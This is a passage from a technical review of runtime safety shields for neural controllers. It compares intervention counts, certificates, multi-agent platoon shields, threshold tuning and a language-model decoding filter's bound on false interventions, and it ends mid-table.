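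Even if 100% of interventions were truly necessary, the certified set might still be smaller than it could be, because overriding a bad network too early also counts as necessary. The platoon needed fewer interventions with a more flexible certificate, which suggests that the shield intervened too early with at least the simpler one.

For the oscillator, Zhu and colleagues examined the unsafe runs that the network produced without the shield. They concluded that 74% of the shield's interventions, about 69,000, were effective, meaning that they prevented an unsafe decision. The other 24,000 or so were ineffective.

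However, unshielded runs can show whether a state was truly unsafe only for the first intervention in each shielded run. With 1,000 runs, there were at most 1,000 first interventions, or about 1% of the total. For the other 99%, the shielded system was already on a path that the unshielded one never took. Zhu and colleagues may have replayed those states or matched them to similar ones in the unsafe runs, but they do not describe doing either. The 74% is therefore a plausible estimate, but the method behind it is unknown. Sampling error is a smaller concern, because the interval would be only about ±4.5 percentage points even if each of the network's 371 failing runs counted as a single observation.

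The paper attributes the ineffective 26% to the large penalty for unsafe states in the score used to fit the backup. If imitating the network closely often leads to unsafe states, the penalty outweighs the score gained from resemblance, and the fitted backup is safe but behaves quite differently from the network.

The backup controller affects interventions indirectly. The certificate is proved for the backup, so the certified set has to suit the backup's behavior. A network that takes a different but equally safe route may leave that set, and the shield will then correct it unnecessarily.

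This is plausible, but Zhu and colleagues did not test it by refitting the backup with a smaller penalty and measuring the effective share again. The polynomial could also be responsible, because a certificate of degree four in 18 variables may miss many states that the backup could handle, however the backup was fitted. Replaying the ineffective interventions with the backup in control after one step would help to separate the two explanations. If the backup could have kept the system safe from the next state, the certificate was too small; otherwise, the backup was the limitation.

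### The share of necessary interventions

Shi and colleagues, who count an intervention as necessary if the system would otherwise have violated the specification, compared the ratio

necessary interventions / all interventions

for their threshold shields and for Zhu and colleagues' polynomial shields on eight systems. The ratio was higher for the threshold shields on every system, by 10.2% on average.

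The direction of this result is more convincing than its size. Shi and colleagues do not say whether 10.2% means percentage points or a relative increase. Their definition also does not specify how long the network would have to continue or whether the shield would come back after one step. In the four-car platoon, the two shields intervened only 17 and 18 times per experiment, so reclassifying one intervention would shift the ratio by about 6 percentage points. They repeated each experiment ten times, which reduces this problem, but the significance tests they report cover the number of interventions, not the ratio. The comparison also favors their own shields, because they tuned the thresholds partly to raise this ratio.

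The published counts give a rough minimum for the share of interventions that were necessary. If the shielded and unshielded runs start from the same states, the first intervention in each run that fails without a shield is necessary. The quadcopter failed in 182 runs, while the threshold shield intervened 232 times and the polynomial shield 296 times. Under this assumption, at least 78% and 61% of their interventions, respectively, were necessary. The smaller CartPole network failed in 47 runs and each shield intervened more than 1,000 times, so the same calculation gives minimums of only 4% and 2%, which are too low to be very informative. For the second pendulum, Shi and colleagues counted fewer interventions than failing runs, so the shielded and unshielded runs may not have started from the same states.

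The number of failing runs is only a lower bound on the number of necessary corrections, because preventing the failure in one run can take many corrections. The network that always accelerates needed 2,500 corrections in a single run. Shi and colleagues point out that corrections can also lead the system into new dangers. Even an unnecessary correction can therefore make a later one necessary.

The number of necessary interventions therefore depends on the shield as well as on the network. On average, the polynomial shields intervened 473 times and the threshold shields 313 times. If, hypothetically, 70% of the polynomial shields' interventions and 80% of the threshold shields' were necessary, there would be about 331 necessary interventions with the polynomial shields and 250 with the threshold shields, even though both protected the same networks and prevented all observed violations.

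### Safe actions that a filter refuses

The intervention rate alone is not enough to determine whether the shield or the controller is at fault. *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (2026) defines it as the expected share of states in which the controller proposes an action outside the permitted set, with each state weighted by how often the *shielded* system visits it. The paper interprets a high rate as a sign of misalignment between the shield and the controller, which is fair because either may need changing.

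Another approach is to start from the safe actions and count how many the filter refuses. Mootz and colleagues did this for filters that work from camera images. The robot plans with a world model, a network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers, called a latent, and predicts how the latent will change. The filter receives only the latent. If a safe scene and a dangerous one produce the same latent, the filter must treat them alike, so a filter that rarely accepts dangerous actions will also refuse safe actions in the safe scene.

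Their test was a ball that had to find its way through a small simulated maze with a block in a random place. They labelled an action unsafe if the ball touched a wall or the block during the action or the braking that followed, which was the case for 16.8% of the logged actions. They then built three filters and set each one to accept about 2% of the unsafe actions:

| What the filter sees | Safe actions refused | Scene pairs told apart |
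| --- | --- | --- |
| Latent of the ordinary world model | 30.2% | 0% |
| Latent of a world model also trained on safety labels | 31.8% | 10% |
| Latent of a separate network trained only on safety labels | 16.1% | 86% |

The last column comes from 600 pairs of scenes that differ only in the position of the block, so the same action is safe in one and unsafe in the other. The ordinary world model's images showed the block, but its latent did not encode it, so its filter gave the same result for both scenes in every pair.

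These filters can look safe simply because they stop the robot. With no filter, the planner reached 72% of the goals that the block did not cut off, but 48% of all episodes ended in a collision with a wall or the block. The filter on the ordinary latent cut collisions to 4% of episodes, but the planner reached only 39% of those goals. With the separate safety network, the planner again reached 72% of them, and 7% of episodes ended in a collision.

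Most of the logged actions were safe, so a filter that refuses only a moderate share of them can still have a large share of needless refusals. The published rates imply that roughly 60% of the first filter's refusals and roughly 45% of the third filter's were of safe actions. These figures describe random actions, and a trained planner would propose a different mix. Mootz and colleagues also label each action by lifting the filter for that action alone, so an action labelled safe may still be the first step towards a crash if the planner stays in control.

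The refusal rate depends heavily on what share of unsafe actions the filter may accept. For the ordinary latent, it rises to 66.8% if the filter may accept only 0.2% of unsafe actions, and falls to 4.1% if it may accept 20%. Comparing two shields by their needless interventions therefore makes sense only if both accept about the same share of unsafe actions.

### A limit on false interventions

In *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026) proved an upper limit on false interventions in language models. An intervention is false if the model's own response would have turned out safe. The model writes its response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Their filter estimates the probability that the finished response will be safe if the model continues on its own, and rejects any token that would bring this probability below a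 threshold.

Applied to a controller, V is the probability that the network alone will finish the run safely from the current state, and the limit becomes

share of safe runs interrupted ≤ c/(1 − c) × (failing runs / safe runs).

If the filter stops every run the first time V falls below c, fewer than a fraction c of the stopped runs would have ended safely, so more than 1 − c would have failed. These failures cannot outnumber all the runs that would fail without the filter, which limits how many safe runs the filter can stop.

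The eight-car platoon failed in 40 of 1,000 runs. At that failure rate, a filter with a threshold of 0.5 could interrupt at most 40 of the 960 safe runs, or 4.2%. A threshold of 0.9 would raise the limit to 37.5%. Einbinder and colleagues prove the result with a martingale, the mathematical model of a fair game. The proof uses nothing specific to language, so the result applies to any controller in a random environment, provided that V is the true probability.

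In practice V has to be estimated, and errors in the estimate can break the guarantee. Einbinder and colleagues address this by calibrating the threshold on responses that the model completed safely without help, so that the filter would have interrupted at most a chosen share of them. In their experiments, the actual rate of false interventions closely followed the chosen rate. Equivalent data for a controller are easy to collect, since simulating the unshielded network produces safe runs. Repeated replays under noise would provide estimates of V.

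The limit covers only whether the filter intervenes in a run that would have been safe. It does not cover how many more interventions follow once the first has put the system on a new path. This is a serious gap for the platoon, where one correction often led to another.

The other difficulty is that Einbinder and colleagues guarantee only that a filtered response ends safely with probability at least c. They also assume that some token above the threshold is always available, but a car may have no such action left, because it cannot stop in one step. On one of their datasets, the filter raised the share of harmless responses from 84% to 93.5%, with a threshold that allowed it to interfere with up to 45% of safe responses. A controller that must never crash would still need a certificate or a tested backup. The probability V could then help identify which of the shield's interventions were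 unnecessary.

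## Shields for several vehicles at once

Zhu and colleagues used a single shield for an eight-car platoon, and it overrode every car whenever one gap became dangerous. Giving each car its own shield would avoid this and make the shields far easier to compute. However, a car's safety also depends on the car behind it, which its shield does not control.

### The size of a joint shield

Brorholt and colleagues study a platoon of ten cars, in which a front car drives freely and nine controlled cars follow it. Speeds range from −10 to 20 m/s, where negative speeds mean reversing. If speeds are even numbers and gaps are whole metres, each car has 16 possible speeds and each gap has 199 permitted values. Two cars then have 16² × 199 = 50,944 permitted states. Each further car adds a speed and a gap, which multiplies the number of states by 16 × 199 = 3,184. Three cars have about 162 million states,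 and ten have about 5 × 10³².

Brorholt and colleagues tried to compute a joint shield for three cars and gave up after 12 hours, with less than 3% of the work done. They then lowered the largest permitted gap from 200 to 50 metres, which left about 10 million states. With this change, the joint shield took 78 minutes to compute, while separate shields for the same task took 3 seconds.

### Why separate shields fail at first

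Brorholt and colleagues number the cars from the back, so car 1 is the last in the line and car 10 is the free one. Among the followers, a shield that keeps the gap in front of the car between 0 and 200 metres exists only for car 1, so it is not possible to give every follower one.

In their model, a collision damages both cars, which stop and no longer respond to their controllers. Car 2 cannot prevent car 1 from hitting it. Once damaged, car 2 cannot keep its distance from car 3 either, because car 3 might reverse into it.

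The safety game therefore has no solution for car 2. Its shield does not observe car 1, so a collision from behind is possible in the game at any moment. Every action in every state could end in damage, so the elimination removes all the states. Brorholt and colleagues note that letting car 2 observe the gap behind it would not help, because it might still have no room to escape when car 1 approaches.

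### A chain of guarantees

The solution is to let car 2 assume that car 1 will never hit it, since car 1's shield guarantees this. Computer scientists call this assume-guarantee reasoning and have long used it to verify programs made of several interacting parts. For the platoon it gives a chain:

1. Car 1, assuming nothing, keeps the gap in front of it safe.
2. Car 2, assuming that car 1 does so, keeps the gap in front of it safe.
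3. Car 3, assuming that cars 1 and 2 do so, keeps the gap in front of it safe, and so on up to car 9.

Let φᵢ be the safety property that agent i must maintain. The rule first restricts the system to the moves that the most permissive shield for φ₁, …, φᵢ₋₁ would allow. Agent i's shield must then guarantee φᵢ in this restricted system. If every agent has such a shield, and the shields together always leave at least one action available, all the properties hold.

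When an agent sees only part of the state, its shield must treat an observation as safe only if every full state that matches it is safe. Otherwise, two agents could take steps that are harmless alone but dangerous together.

The order of the chain prevents circular reasoning. If the guarantees for cars 1 and 2 each held only when the other did, both could fail together without contradicting either proof.

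All nine followers have the same task, so they can all use the same shield. Computing it took 6.5 seconds and would take no longer for a longer platoon. The cars do not communicate while driving, because the engineer has already divided up the responsibilities. Brorholt and colleagues compare this to human drivers, who watch the car in front and rely on the driver behind to do the same.

However, if car 1 has no shield or its shield fails, it can hit car 2. Car 2 may then stop abruptly with nothing ahead of it, or car 3 may reverse into it, and none of the later guarantees in the chain holds.

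Someone also has to find suitable guarantees, which Brorholt and colleagues call "an art". Their second example is a chemical plant with ten linked tanks. No tank may overflow, and the two tanks that supply customers may not run dry. One of these two cannot meet peak demand from its outside supplier alone, so it has no local shield unless the tanks feeding it also never run dry. The original specification did not require this, so Brorholt and colleagues added the requirement by hand. Computing all the shields then took less than a second.

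The guarantees also simplify learning. Since no car can be hit from behind, what a follower observes depends only on the cars ahead. Brorholt and colleagues could therefore train the followers one at a time, starting at the front, with each new car learning to follow cars whose behaviour was already fixed. They measured the sum of the nine gaps over 100 seconds:

| Controller | Total cost | Average gap |
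| --- | --- | --- |
| Random actions, shielded | 71,871 | about 80 m |
| Trained one car at a time, shielded | 26,435 | about 29 m |
| Best unshielded neural controller | 16,854 | about 19 m |

A single shielded policy that chose all nine actions did only slightly better than random. The best unshielded controller kept the cars closer together, at the risk of a crash. Other training runs of the same algorithm often ended with costs above 100,000, mainly because of penalties for unsafe states.

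### What cars lose by not coordinating

Separate shields rule out some manoeuvres that are safe only if two cars act together. Suppose two neighbouring followers are 1 metre apart at equal speeds. The table gives the gap one second later for each pair of actions.

| Front car | Rear car brakes | Rear car holds speed | Rear car accelerates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brakes | 1 m | collision | collision |
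| Holds speed | 2 m | 1 m | collision |
| Accelerates | 3 m | 2 m | 1 m |

If only these two cars matter, a joint shield can allow six of the nine combinations. The rear car's own shield has no access to the front car's next action, so it must require braking, the only action that is safe whatever the front car does. This leaves three combinations and rules out the most natural one, in which both cars hold their speed.

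At higher speeds the loss is considerable. In Brorholt and colleagues' model, a car doing 20 m/s behind another at the same speed may hold its speed only if the gap is more than 30 metres, because the front car might start braking in that second and continue until it reverses at 10 m/s. If the rear car starts braking one second later, the gap shrinks by 1 metre in the first second, 2 metres in each of the next 14, and 1 metre in the last. A joint shield could let the two cars drive much closer together by making them brake at the same moment.

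#### Splitting a joint shield

In *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Melcer, Amato and Tripakis split a joint shield into local ones. For each situation, their algorithm picks one safe combination of actions, then tries to add further actions for each agent in turn. It accepts a new action only if every combination with the other agents' permitted actions is safe and all agents can still work out the shield's next state without communicating.

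For the two cars 1 metre apart, the result depends on the starting combination and the order in which the algorithm tries the actions. If the algorithm starts with both cars braking, the front car may do anything and the rear car must brake. If it starts with both holding their speed, the front car may hold or accelerate and the rear car may brake or hold, which permits four combinations. But the front car is then not allowed to brake, which would be dangerous if a third car ahead of it could brake at any time.

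Melcer and colleagues tested the method with two agents moving on a grid, each with five possible actions. On average, the joint shield allowed 23.30 of the 25 joint actions and the split shield allowed 22.07. In a second task, where the agents had momentum, the averages were 21.67 and 20.81. Agents with either kind of shield had no violations in testing, while unshielded agents in the hardest version of the momentum task averaged 115.7 violations per 100 episodes.

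These averages probably understate the loss in a platoon. They include many situations where the agents are far apart and almost any action is safe, whereas cars in a platoon are always close together. The method also requires computing the joint shield before splitting it. In the grid task, computing it took about five minutes for only two agents, while splitting it took less than 30 seconds. The size of a joint shield tends to grow exponentially with the number of agents.

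#### Contracts that depend on each other

The rear car could safely hold its speed if the front car were guaranteed not to brake. Brorholt and colleagues' chain cannot include this guarantee, because the front car already relies on the rear car not to hit it. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) allows such mutual dependence. Its method uses a contract, which is a set of guarantees, one per agent, and certifies the whole contract at once.

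Their algorithm works like the safety game. It tracks the state of the system together with the status of every promise, and discards states where a promise is already broken. It keeps any other state only if each agent can be given a set of permitted actions such that every combination of them leads to a state that is also kept. The algorithm certifies the contract if the starting state is kept and the promises together imply the safety specification. The promises can depend on one another because the proof is by induction over time steps, not along a chain of agents. If all the promises hold now, the permitted actions ensure that they all hold at the next step.

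In one task, a runner has to pass through doors that stay open only while other agents stand on pressure plates, and it must always have a way back until it reaches the goal. An ordinary local shield has to assume that the others might walk away, so it never lets the runner through. If the others promise to stay until the runner reaches the goal, the runner's shield can let it pass.

The drawback is that certification again covers the joint state of all the agents. Adalat and colleagues' platoon has only three cars, with speeds of at most 2 m/s and gaps below 20 metres. The promises available to the search included leading smoothly and following conservatively. The search considered 12,001 contracts and certified 22, only one of which was stricter than the safety specification. For a platoon, where each car can rely on the cars behind it, the chain scales much better. Contracts are more useful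 when no such order exists or when the chain would rule out too many good manoeuvres.

### Overriding only the vehicles in danger

If one controller commands all the vehicles, it can look for the smallest group that needs correcting. Zhang, Bastani and Kumar (2019), in *MAMPS*, extended model predictive shielding to groups of robots in this way. At each step their shield does the following:

1. Assume that every robot executes its network's action.
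2. Predict the next state, then simulate all the robots braking from there. Find the robots that would collide or fail to stop.
3. If there are none, execute the actions. Otherwise, switch those robots to the backup controller and return to step 2.
4. If a pass finds only robots that have already switched, switch all the robots.

A pass can switch several robots at once. Further passes are necessary because braking one robot may endanger another. In Zhang and colleagues' example, the middle of three robots is about to hit an obstacle. If it brakes, the robot on its right will run into it, so that robot has to brake too. The robot on the left can continue. In a platoon, the same procedure would brake the vehicles behind only as far back as necessary.

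Checking every possible group would take up to 2ⁿ simulations for n robots, or 1,024 for ten. This procedure needs at most n + 1, although it may override more robots than necessary. Like ordinary model predictive shielding, it stays safe because it can always switch all the robots to the backup.

In the experiments, three or four robots had to reach separate goals among three or four obstacles. With four of each, the networks alone kept a robot safe for a whole episode less than half the time. Zhang and colleagues' shield kept every robot safe in all 500 episodes, as did a simpler shield that made all the robots brake whenever one was in danger. In many cases, the robots reached their goals ten times as often with Zhang and colleagues' shield as with the simpler one. Their shield did almost as well as the unshielded networks at reaching goals with three robots but much worse with four, probably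 because the robots got in each other's way more often.

The method needs the full state of every vehicle and an exact model without randomness. The front car in Brorholt and colleagues' platoon chooses its acceleration at random, which would violate this assumption. Their local shields account for anything that car might do.

#### Learned shields

Neural networks can also learn the safety condition itself. In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Through Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions*, Deng, Li and colleagues argue that existing methods, including shielding, offer only soft guarantees. This is true of some multi-agent shields, but not all. Brorholt and colleagues mention one design in which nearby agents merge their shields but look only a fixed number of steps ahead, so a crash may become unavoidable beyond that horizon. The chain of guarantees that Brorholt and colleagues themselves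 propose holds indefinitely in its model.

A learned barrier function, like a learned value function, still needs a proof of safety. Brorholt and colleagues point out that training a network to satisfy the conditions of a barrier certificate encourages safety but does not guarantee it.

### Platoons of two to ten cars

*It's Time to Play Safe* (Bloem, Jensen and colleagues, 2020) gave the followers in a platoon local shields before Brorholt and colleagues published their rule. A single trained controller chose every follower's acceleration, and the shields corrected unsafe choices. The controller earned more reward for smaller gaps, but a gap was unsafe if it was 5 metres or less, or more than 200 metres. The front car accelerated and braked at random.

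Bloem and colleagues trained separate controllers for platoons of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 cars and ran 1,000 simulations of each combination, with up to 2,000 time steps per simulation. (The caption of their results gives 10,000 simulations, but that cannot be right. With 983 crashes in 10,000 runs, the ten-car platoon would have lasted more than 1,800 steps on average, and the reported figure is 544.)

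| Cars | Crashes without shield | Reward without shield | Reward, shield added after training | Reward, shield in training and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 703 | 747 | 915 | 603 |
| 4 | 13 | 1,070 | 685 | 393 |
| 6 | 0 | 638 | 617 | 375 |
| 8 | 85 | 477 | 495 | 386 |
| 10 | 983 | 170 | 608 | 342 |

No shielded platoon crashed. For every number of cars, adding the shield only after training gave a reward 28% to 78% higher than also using it during training. Bloem and colleagues say that more experiments are needed to understand this effect. They also note that the controllers had learned different, locally optimal ways of driving, which may explain why the number of crashes without a shield does not rise steadily with the number of cars.

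The results for four cars suggest that many interventions were unnecessary. Only 13 of the 1,000 unshielded runs crashed, yet adding the shield lowered the average reward by 36%. Thirteen runs could not account for such a large loss, so the shield must have changed many runs that would have ended safely. At least the first intervention in each of those runs was unnecessary against this particular front car. The shield intervened because the front car could have braked hard, even though it rarely did so for long.

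Bloem and colleagues also describe shields that are guaranteed to return control to the controller within a fixed time after a fault. This would be valuable in a platoon where one correction leads to another. But the guarantee assumes that the controller makes a single error and then behaves correctly, so it would not cover a network that keeps proposing unsafe actions, as Zhu and colleagues' eight-car network did. The platoon experiments used shields without this guarantee.

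### Changing lanes and joining a platoon

When vehicles communicate by radio, their shields do not have to allow for the worst case from every neighbour. Hegde and Bouroche (2026) tested this in *A Collaborative Safety Shield for Safe and Efficient CAV Lane Changes* for automated cars merging onto a busy motorway. An earlier version of their barrier-function shield was designed for the possibility that every neighbouring car might make the most dangerous move available. In the new version, each car receives its neighbours' positions and the speeds that those neighbours' shields have already approved.

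A car therefore has to wait for the decisions of the cars it depends on. If two cars waited for each other, neither could decide. Hegde and Bouroche avoid this by excluding the car that would be behind in the target lane from these dependencies and assuming the worst about it, as before. Brorholt and colleagues need an order without loops for their proof, while the cars here need one to calculate their actions in time.

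In the simulations, 7 to 11 cars shared a 100-metre merging section. The shields had to keep each car at least half a second behind the one in front. The table gives averages over 100 test episodes for controllers from five training runs.

| Shield | Reward used in training | Smallest time gap | Average speed | Cars that merged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | original | 0.00 s | 26.26 m/s | 76.91% |
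| Central, priority-based | original | 0.00 s | 25.83 m/s | 89.08% |
| Worst-case | original | 0.72 s | 21.95 m/s | 52.75% |
| Worst-case | new | 0.64 s | 23.87 m/s | 69.95% |
| Shared decisions | original | 0.59 s | 23.23 m/s | 69.26% |
| Shared decisions | new | 0.59 s | 24.71 m/s | 83.36% |

Sharing decisions raised the proportion of cars that merged by 17 percentage points with the original reward and by 13 with the new one, which gave more weight to speed and merging. About one car in six still failed to merge. More cars merged with the central shield, but its smallest time gap was zero, so it did not prevent collisions, though the number of collisions is unclear from that figure.

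Human drivers make this kind of cooperation harder because they don't announce their decisions and have no shield. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Control of CAV Platoon Joining Maneuvers in Mixed Traffic* (Yin, Kasmi and Farhi, 2026) simulates an automated car that leaves a lane with human drivers and joins the back of a platoon in a separate lane. Every half second, the car either changes lane or chooses one of five accelerations. The best controller, trained with penalties for risky behaviour, joined the platoon in about 98% of attempts and collided in less than 1%.

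The penalties produced those rates without a shield. Yin and colleagues also tested an external safety controller based on time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. It prevented collisions effectively, but its interventions could make joining less efficient.

Time to collision is easy to calculate, but a fixed limit on it does not define a set of recoverable states. If a car closes at speed w on a lead car that holds a steady speed, and can brake at b, it needs a gap of more than w²/(2b), which corresponds to a time to collision of w/(2b). With braking of 2 m/s², that is 2.5 seconds at a closing speed of 10 m/s but 5 seconds at 20 m/s, so a limit of 3 seconds would be sufficient in the first case and too short in the second. At equal speeds the time to collision is infinite, so even a very small gap satisfies the limit.

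A car that joins at the back would also become car 1 in Brorholt and colleagues' chain. All the other guarantees would then depend on its shield, so the platoon would need to check that shield before letting the car in.

### What the studies assume and measure

The methods differ in what information the vehicles need while driving. Most of the studies do not report how often their shields intervened.

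| Study | Communication while driving | What the shield must observe | Model of the dynamics | Main results reported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brorholt and colleagues | none | own speed, speed of the car ahead, gap | known, finite; the car ahead may do anything | cost, safe runs |
| Melcer and colleagues | none | a description of the situation that all agents can compute | known, covering every possible change | reward, violations, permitted actions |
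| Adalat and colleagues | none, if each agent can work out its permitted actions | enough to do so | known, finite | reward |
| Zhang and colleagues | central control | full state of all robots and obstacles | known, no randomness | safety, goals reached |
| Bloem and colleagues | one controller for all followers | local state of each follower | known, with timing; random front car in tests | crashes, reward |
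| Hegde and Bouroche | radio, up to 180 m | neighbours' states and approved speeds | simplified model of car motion | time gap, speed, merges |
| Yin and colleagues | radio, up to 200 m | speeds and distances of surrounding vehicles | simulated traffic with human drivers | successful joins, collisions |

Adalat and colleagues also recorded intervention statistics, but they mainly compare rewards. Brorholt and colleagues use pre-shields, so there are no rejected proposals to count. An experimenter could instead compute which action the controller would have chosen without the restriction.

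With several shields, the intervention rate also needs a clearer definition, because interventions can be counted per car or per time step. Suppose each of nine followers needs a correction in 1% of its decisions, independently of the others. The rate is 1% per car, but at least one car is corrected in 8.6% of time steps. Zhu and colleagues count their 1,080 interventions in time steps for the whole platoon, so comparing them with local shields requires both the per-car and per-time-step counts.

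The replay test for necessary interventions needs a similar adjustment. To find out whether car 2 needed a correction, the experimenter should switch off only car 2's shield. If all the shields are off, car 1 may cause a crash unrelated to car 2's action, and the experimenter would wrongly count the correction as necessary.

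## Changing the shield so that it intervenes less

An engineer who cannot retrain a network can still change its shield, but some networks need frequent correction under any shield. In the two-car model, a network that always accelerates must be corrected in at least half of all steps. A better shield can avoid needless interventions and sometimes reduce the number of necessary ones, but not below such a minimum. Other changes only make control switch less often between the network and the shield, and some leave the system without a proof of safety.

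### Proving more states safe

The most direct way to make the shield intervene less is to enlarge the certified set. Zhu and colleagues varied the degree of the polynomial in the barrier certificate, since a higher-degree polynomial can follow the edge of the recoverable states more closely. The counts in the table are much higher than in their main results for the same systems, so only comparisons within the table are reliable.

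| System | Degree | Verification time | Interventions | Extra running time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pendulum | 2 | no certificate in 2 hours | – | – |
| Pendulum | 4 | 22.6 s | 40,542 | 7.82% |
| Pendulum | 8 | 23.6 s | 30,787 | 8.79% |
| Self-driving car | 2 | no certificate in 2 hours | – | – |
| Self-driving car | 4 | 24 s | 128,851 | 6.97% |
| Self-driving car | 8 | 25.1 s | 123,671 | 26.85% |
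| Eight-car platoon | 2 | 172.9 s | 43,952 | 8.36% |
| Eight-car platoon | 4 | 540.2 s | 37,990 | 9.19% |
| Eight-car platoon | 8 | no certificate in 2 hours | – | – |

Degree eight is worthwhile for the pendulum, where it adds only one second to verification and about one percentage point to the running-time overhead. For the self-driving car, it achieves little and nearly quadruples the overhead. The number of terms may explain part of this difference. Going from degree four to eight takes a polynomial from 15 terms to 45 with the pendulum's two variables, but from 70 to 495 with the car's four. The number of terms can't explain all of it, because the platoon's polynomial can grow from 153 terms to 4,845 between degrees two and four, yet its overhead rose by less than one percentage point.

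The proof of safety still holds after this change, because the shield applies the same rule with a different certificate. The change removes an intervention if the network would have turned back by itself within the newly certified states, but only delays it if the network would have kept heading for the edge. The small improvement for the self-driving car could therefore mean that the network kept heading for the edge, or that the new certificate covered few additional states.

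A higher degree does not guarantee a larger set either, since any polynomial that meets the three conditions is a valid certificate, whatever the size of its set. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a solver that chooses a linear backup controller together with an ellipsoid of certified states, and explicitly maximizes the ellipsoid's volume.

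*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* enlarges the set piece by piece. For a robot that follows a path, it first certifies a core region in which the backup provably steers the robot back to the path. It then adds surrounding states if a reachability calculation shows that the backup will bring the robot safely from them into the core. It also divides the operating conditions into ranges and certifies each one separately, so the robot can use the region for its present conditions instead of one that has to hold in all of them. Similarly, two cars could be allowed a shorter gap on a dry road than on ice. Most of the work happens in advance, and the check at runtime took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at most.

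### Tuning the threshold

The shield of Shi and colleagues has no certified set to enlarge at runtime. It intervenes when the network's action differs from the backup's by more than a threshold λ, so the remedy is to choose λ well. They look for the value that minimises

log(V + 1) − N/(I + 1)

where V is the number of safety violations, I the number of interventions, and N the number of necessary ones. With no violations, the first term is zero and the score depends only on the share of interventions that were necessary.

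A threshold that allows a violation can still score better than one that allows none. If the logarithm is natural, one violation adds 0.69, and raising the share of necessary interventions from 15% to 90% would outweigh that. Two violations add 1.10, which no increase in the share can offset. The score also rewards a high share of necessary interventions rather than a low number of needless ones. A threshold with 90 necessary interventions out of 100 scores better than one with 8 out of 10, although it causes 10 needless interventions instead of 2.

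No formula gives the score for a particular λ, so each value has to be tried in simulation. Bayesian optimisation keeps the number of trials small:

1. Simulate the shielded system with some threshold, count V, N and I, and compute the score.
2. Fit a Gaussian process to the scores so far. This is a statistical model that predicts the score of every untried threshold and how uncertain that prediction is.
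3. Choose the threshold with the largest expected improvement on the best score so far. It may have a good predicted score, or lie in a range where the model is still unsure.
4. Return to step 1 with this threshold, and stop after a fixed number of rounds.

For the pendulum, the search returned λ ≈ 0.22. The next table compares the tuned shields with shields built by Zhu and colleagues' method, across 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps each.

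| System | Polynomial shield | Tuned threshold | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quadcopter | 296 | 232 | 22% |
| Pendulum, 1 m | 50 | 45 | 10% |
| Pendulum, 1.5 m | 211 | 120 | 43% |
| CartPole, smaller network | 1,941 | 1,133 | 42% |
| CartPole, larger network | 826 | 690 | 16% |
| Self-driving, wide road | 147 | 127 | 14% |
| Self-driving, narrow road | 292 | 139 | 52% |
| Four-car platoon | 18 | 17 | 6% |
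| Average | 473 | 313 | 34% |

The paper's summary gives an average of 384 interventions for the tuned shields, but the eight counts average 313. The smaller CartPole network dominates the averages because it accounts for 63% of all the interventions avoided. The mean of the eight individual reductions is about 26%. The platoon had only one fewer intervention.

These figures compare two complete designs, which also use different backup controllers. To isolate the effect of the threshold, Shi and colleagues kept their own backup and drew λ at random. Interventions rose from 313 to 642, and 11.7% of runs ended in a violation. The shield could intervene twice as often and still protect less because these figures are averages over random thresholds, some so small that they cause many needless overrides and others so large that they let dangerous actions through. The backup matters as well, since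 there were 390 interventions when the threshold was tuned but the backup was not refined.

Tuning the threshold raises the share of interventions that are necessary, so most of those it removes should be unnecessary. The threshold rule has no proof of safety, and tuning cannot provide one. If the machine or the network changes, the old threshold may no longer be safe, and only new simulations would show this.

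### Minimal intervention under changing rules

Some interventions are needless because the shield enforces a rule that does not currently apply. A robot in an unknown building must avoid whatever obstacles it finds, but a shield designed for every possible obstacle at once would hardly let it move. In *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025) adapt the shield to the obstacles in view.

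A shield is minimally intervening if it overrides an action only when some disturbance could carry the system out of the states the shield can protect after that action. Such a shield can be built from the most permissive rule of the safety game, which lists the safe actions for each state.

The robot's field of view is a square divided into cells, 400 in the coarsest version, and any combination of cells may contain an obstacle. Computing a shield for each of the 2⁴⁰⁰ combinations is impossible. For each cell, the method computes in advance a list of the actions that are safe if that cell contains an obstacle. While the robot is moving, the method takes the lists for the cells that do contain obstacles and keeps only the actions that appear on all of them. An action that is safe for all the obstacles together must be safe for each one separately, so it appears on all of these lists.

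That can leave a state with no action. In a platoon, the rule for the gap in front might allow a car only to brake, while the rule for the gap behind allows it only to accelerate. The algorithm therefore removes such states by the same elimination as in the safety game. It was up to five times faster than computing the shield from scratch because it starts from the shortened lists.

The proof holds if the obstacles stand still and the model is correct. To keep it valid, the shield treats everything outside the field of view as an obstacle, and the previous shield stays in force until a new one covers the robot's current state. Both precautions can cause overrides for obstacles that do not exist, and in some simulations the robot got stuck. The shield also intervenes minimally only for a model that divides positions, headings and actions into a grid. A finer grid makes the shield more permissive,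 but it raised the preparation time from 3 to 19 minutes. Adapting the shield took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step, which is often too slow for a robot whose model advances every 0.1 seconds.

### The fewest corrections over a whole run

A minimally intervening shield never overrides an action that is still safe, but it may need more interventions in total than a stricter shield. Suppose a network accelerates whenever its car is closing in on the one ahead, and otherwise holds its speed. The cars start 20 metres apart with a closing speed of 2 m/s. Three shields, all of them safe, give these results:

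| Shield | Gap and closing speed at each intervention | Interventions | Final gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waits until accelerating is unsafe, then brakes | 12 m, 6 m/s; 7 m, 4 m/s; 4 m, 2 m/s | 3 | 3 m |
| Waits as well, then takes the safe action nearest to the network's | 12 m, 6 m/s; 7 m, 4 m/s; 4 m, 2 m/s; 2 m, 2 m/s | 4 | 1 m |
| Brakes at once, though accelerating is still safe | 20 m, 2 m/s | 1 | 19 m |

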